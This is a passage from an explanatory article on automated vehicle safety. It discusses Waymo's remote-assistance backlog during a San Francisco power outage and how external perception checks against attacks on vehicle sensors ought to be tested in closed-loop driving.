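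Waymo says its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The outage also caused a spike and a backlog in confirmation requests, and some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, cites 1,593 stoppages in data that Waymo gave to the state regulator. Just over 800 of its vehicles had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in total. Even if all of them had been on duty with no other cities to cover, each would have had about 11 of these vehicles to look after.

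The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo's representative as saying that its vehicles obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". City staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and waited 53 minutes on one of those calls.

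Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, but the software's requests overloaded the operation. Many vehicles apparently had a workable plan and were waiting for someone to approve it. Waymo's account doesn't suggest that the vehicles had misread most of the intersections.

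The base-rate calculation above treats each vehicle separately, so it would not predict such a backlog. An average of one request per vehicle per day might be easy to handle if the requests came at different times. But a power failure, a snowstorm or a bad software update can make hundreds of vehicles send requests within minutes. The same could happen with an external check if low winter sun made it flag every car's camera as unreliable at once. The staff and procedures behind a fallback therefore have to be able to handle the busiest hour.

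Waymo's director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now inform its whole fleet about a regional outage, so the vehicles don't need to send a request at each dark traffic light. An external check could similarly raise its alarm threshold when there is a known harmless cause. An attacker might benefit from the higher threshold, so it should apply only to the alarms that the known cause explains.

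### Tests in which the vehicle reacts

Most tests of external checks use recorded data. Researchers can count the alarms, but the alarms don't change where the vehicle goes next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle reacts to the alarms, and its sensors record what happens next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a check prevents collisions or causes new ones.

Few of the checks in the earlier sections have published results of this kind. In the road tests of PercepGuard and of the check that compares boxes with masks, the alarms did not affect the driving. *AD²* measured detection separately from its simulated drives.

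The simulations of AdROD's additional detectors and of Perception Simplex's safety channel come closer. The AdROD drives show how well the defense works under attack, but not how often it would disturb a city drive without attackers.

The driving scores in *AD²* give a rough idea of this tradeoff. Interfuser, which has a safety controller, scored about 26 points less than Transfuser without an attack, but 34 points more when an attack blurred every 11th image. On average, Interfuser would score higher only if such attacks affected more than about 43% of drives. The two systems differ in many other ways, and each score apparently comes from a single drive, so these results don't measure the controller's effect.

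A better test would run one driving system on the same routes in four conditions, with and without an attack and with the check on and off, and count collisions, hard braking and unfinished trips in each. Drives without an attack should greatly outnumber the others, because rare false alarms won't show up in a few dozen runs. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what the vehicle does after an alarm, since the same check could look excellent if an alarm warns the planner but dangerous if it stops the car.

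The closest thing to such a test on real roads may be the change Uber made after the Tempe crash. The company shortened the one-second delay in stages and watched for unnecessary hard braking before removing the delay. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a vehicle needs much less distance to stop and meets far fewer situations than in normal service.
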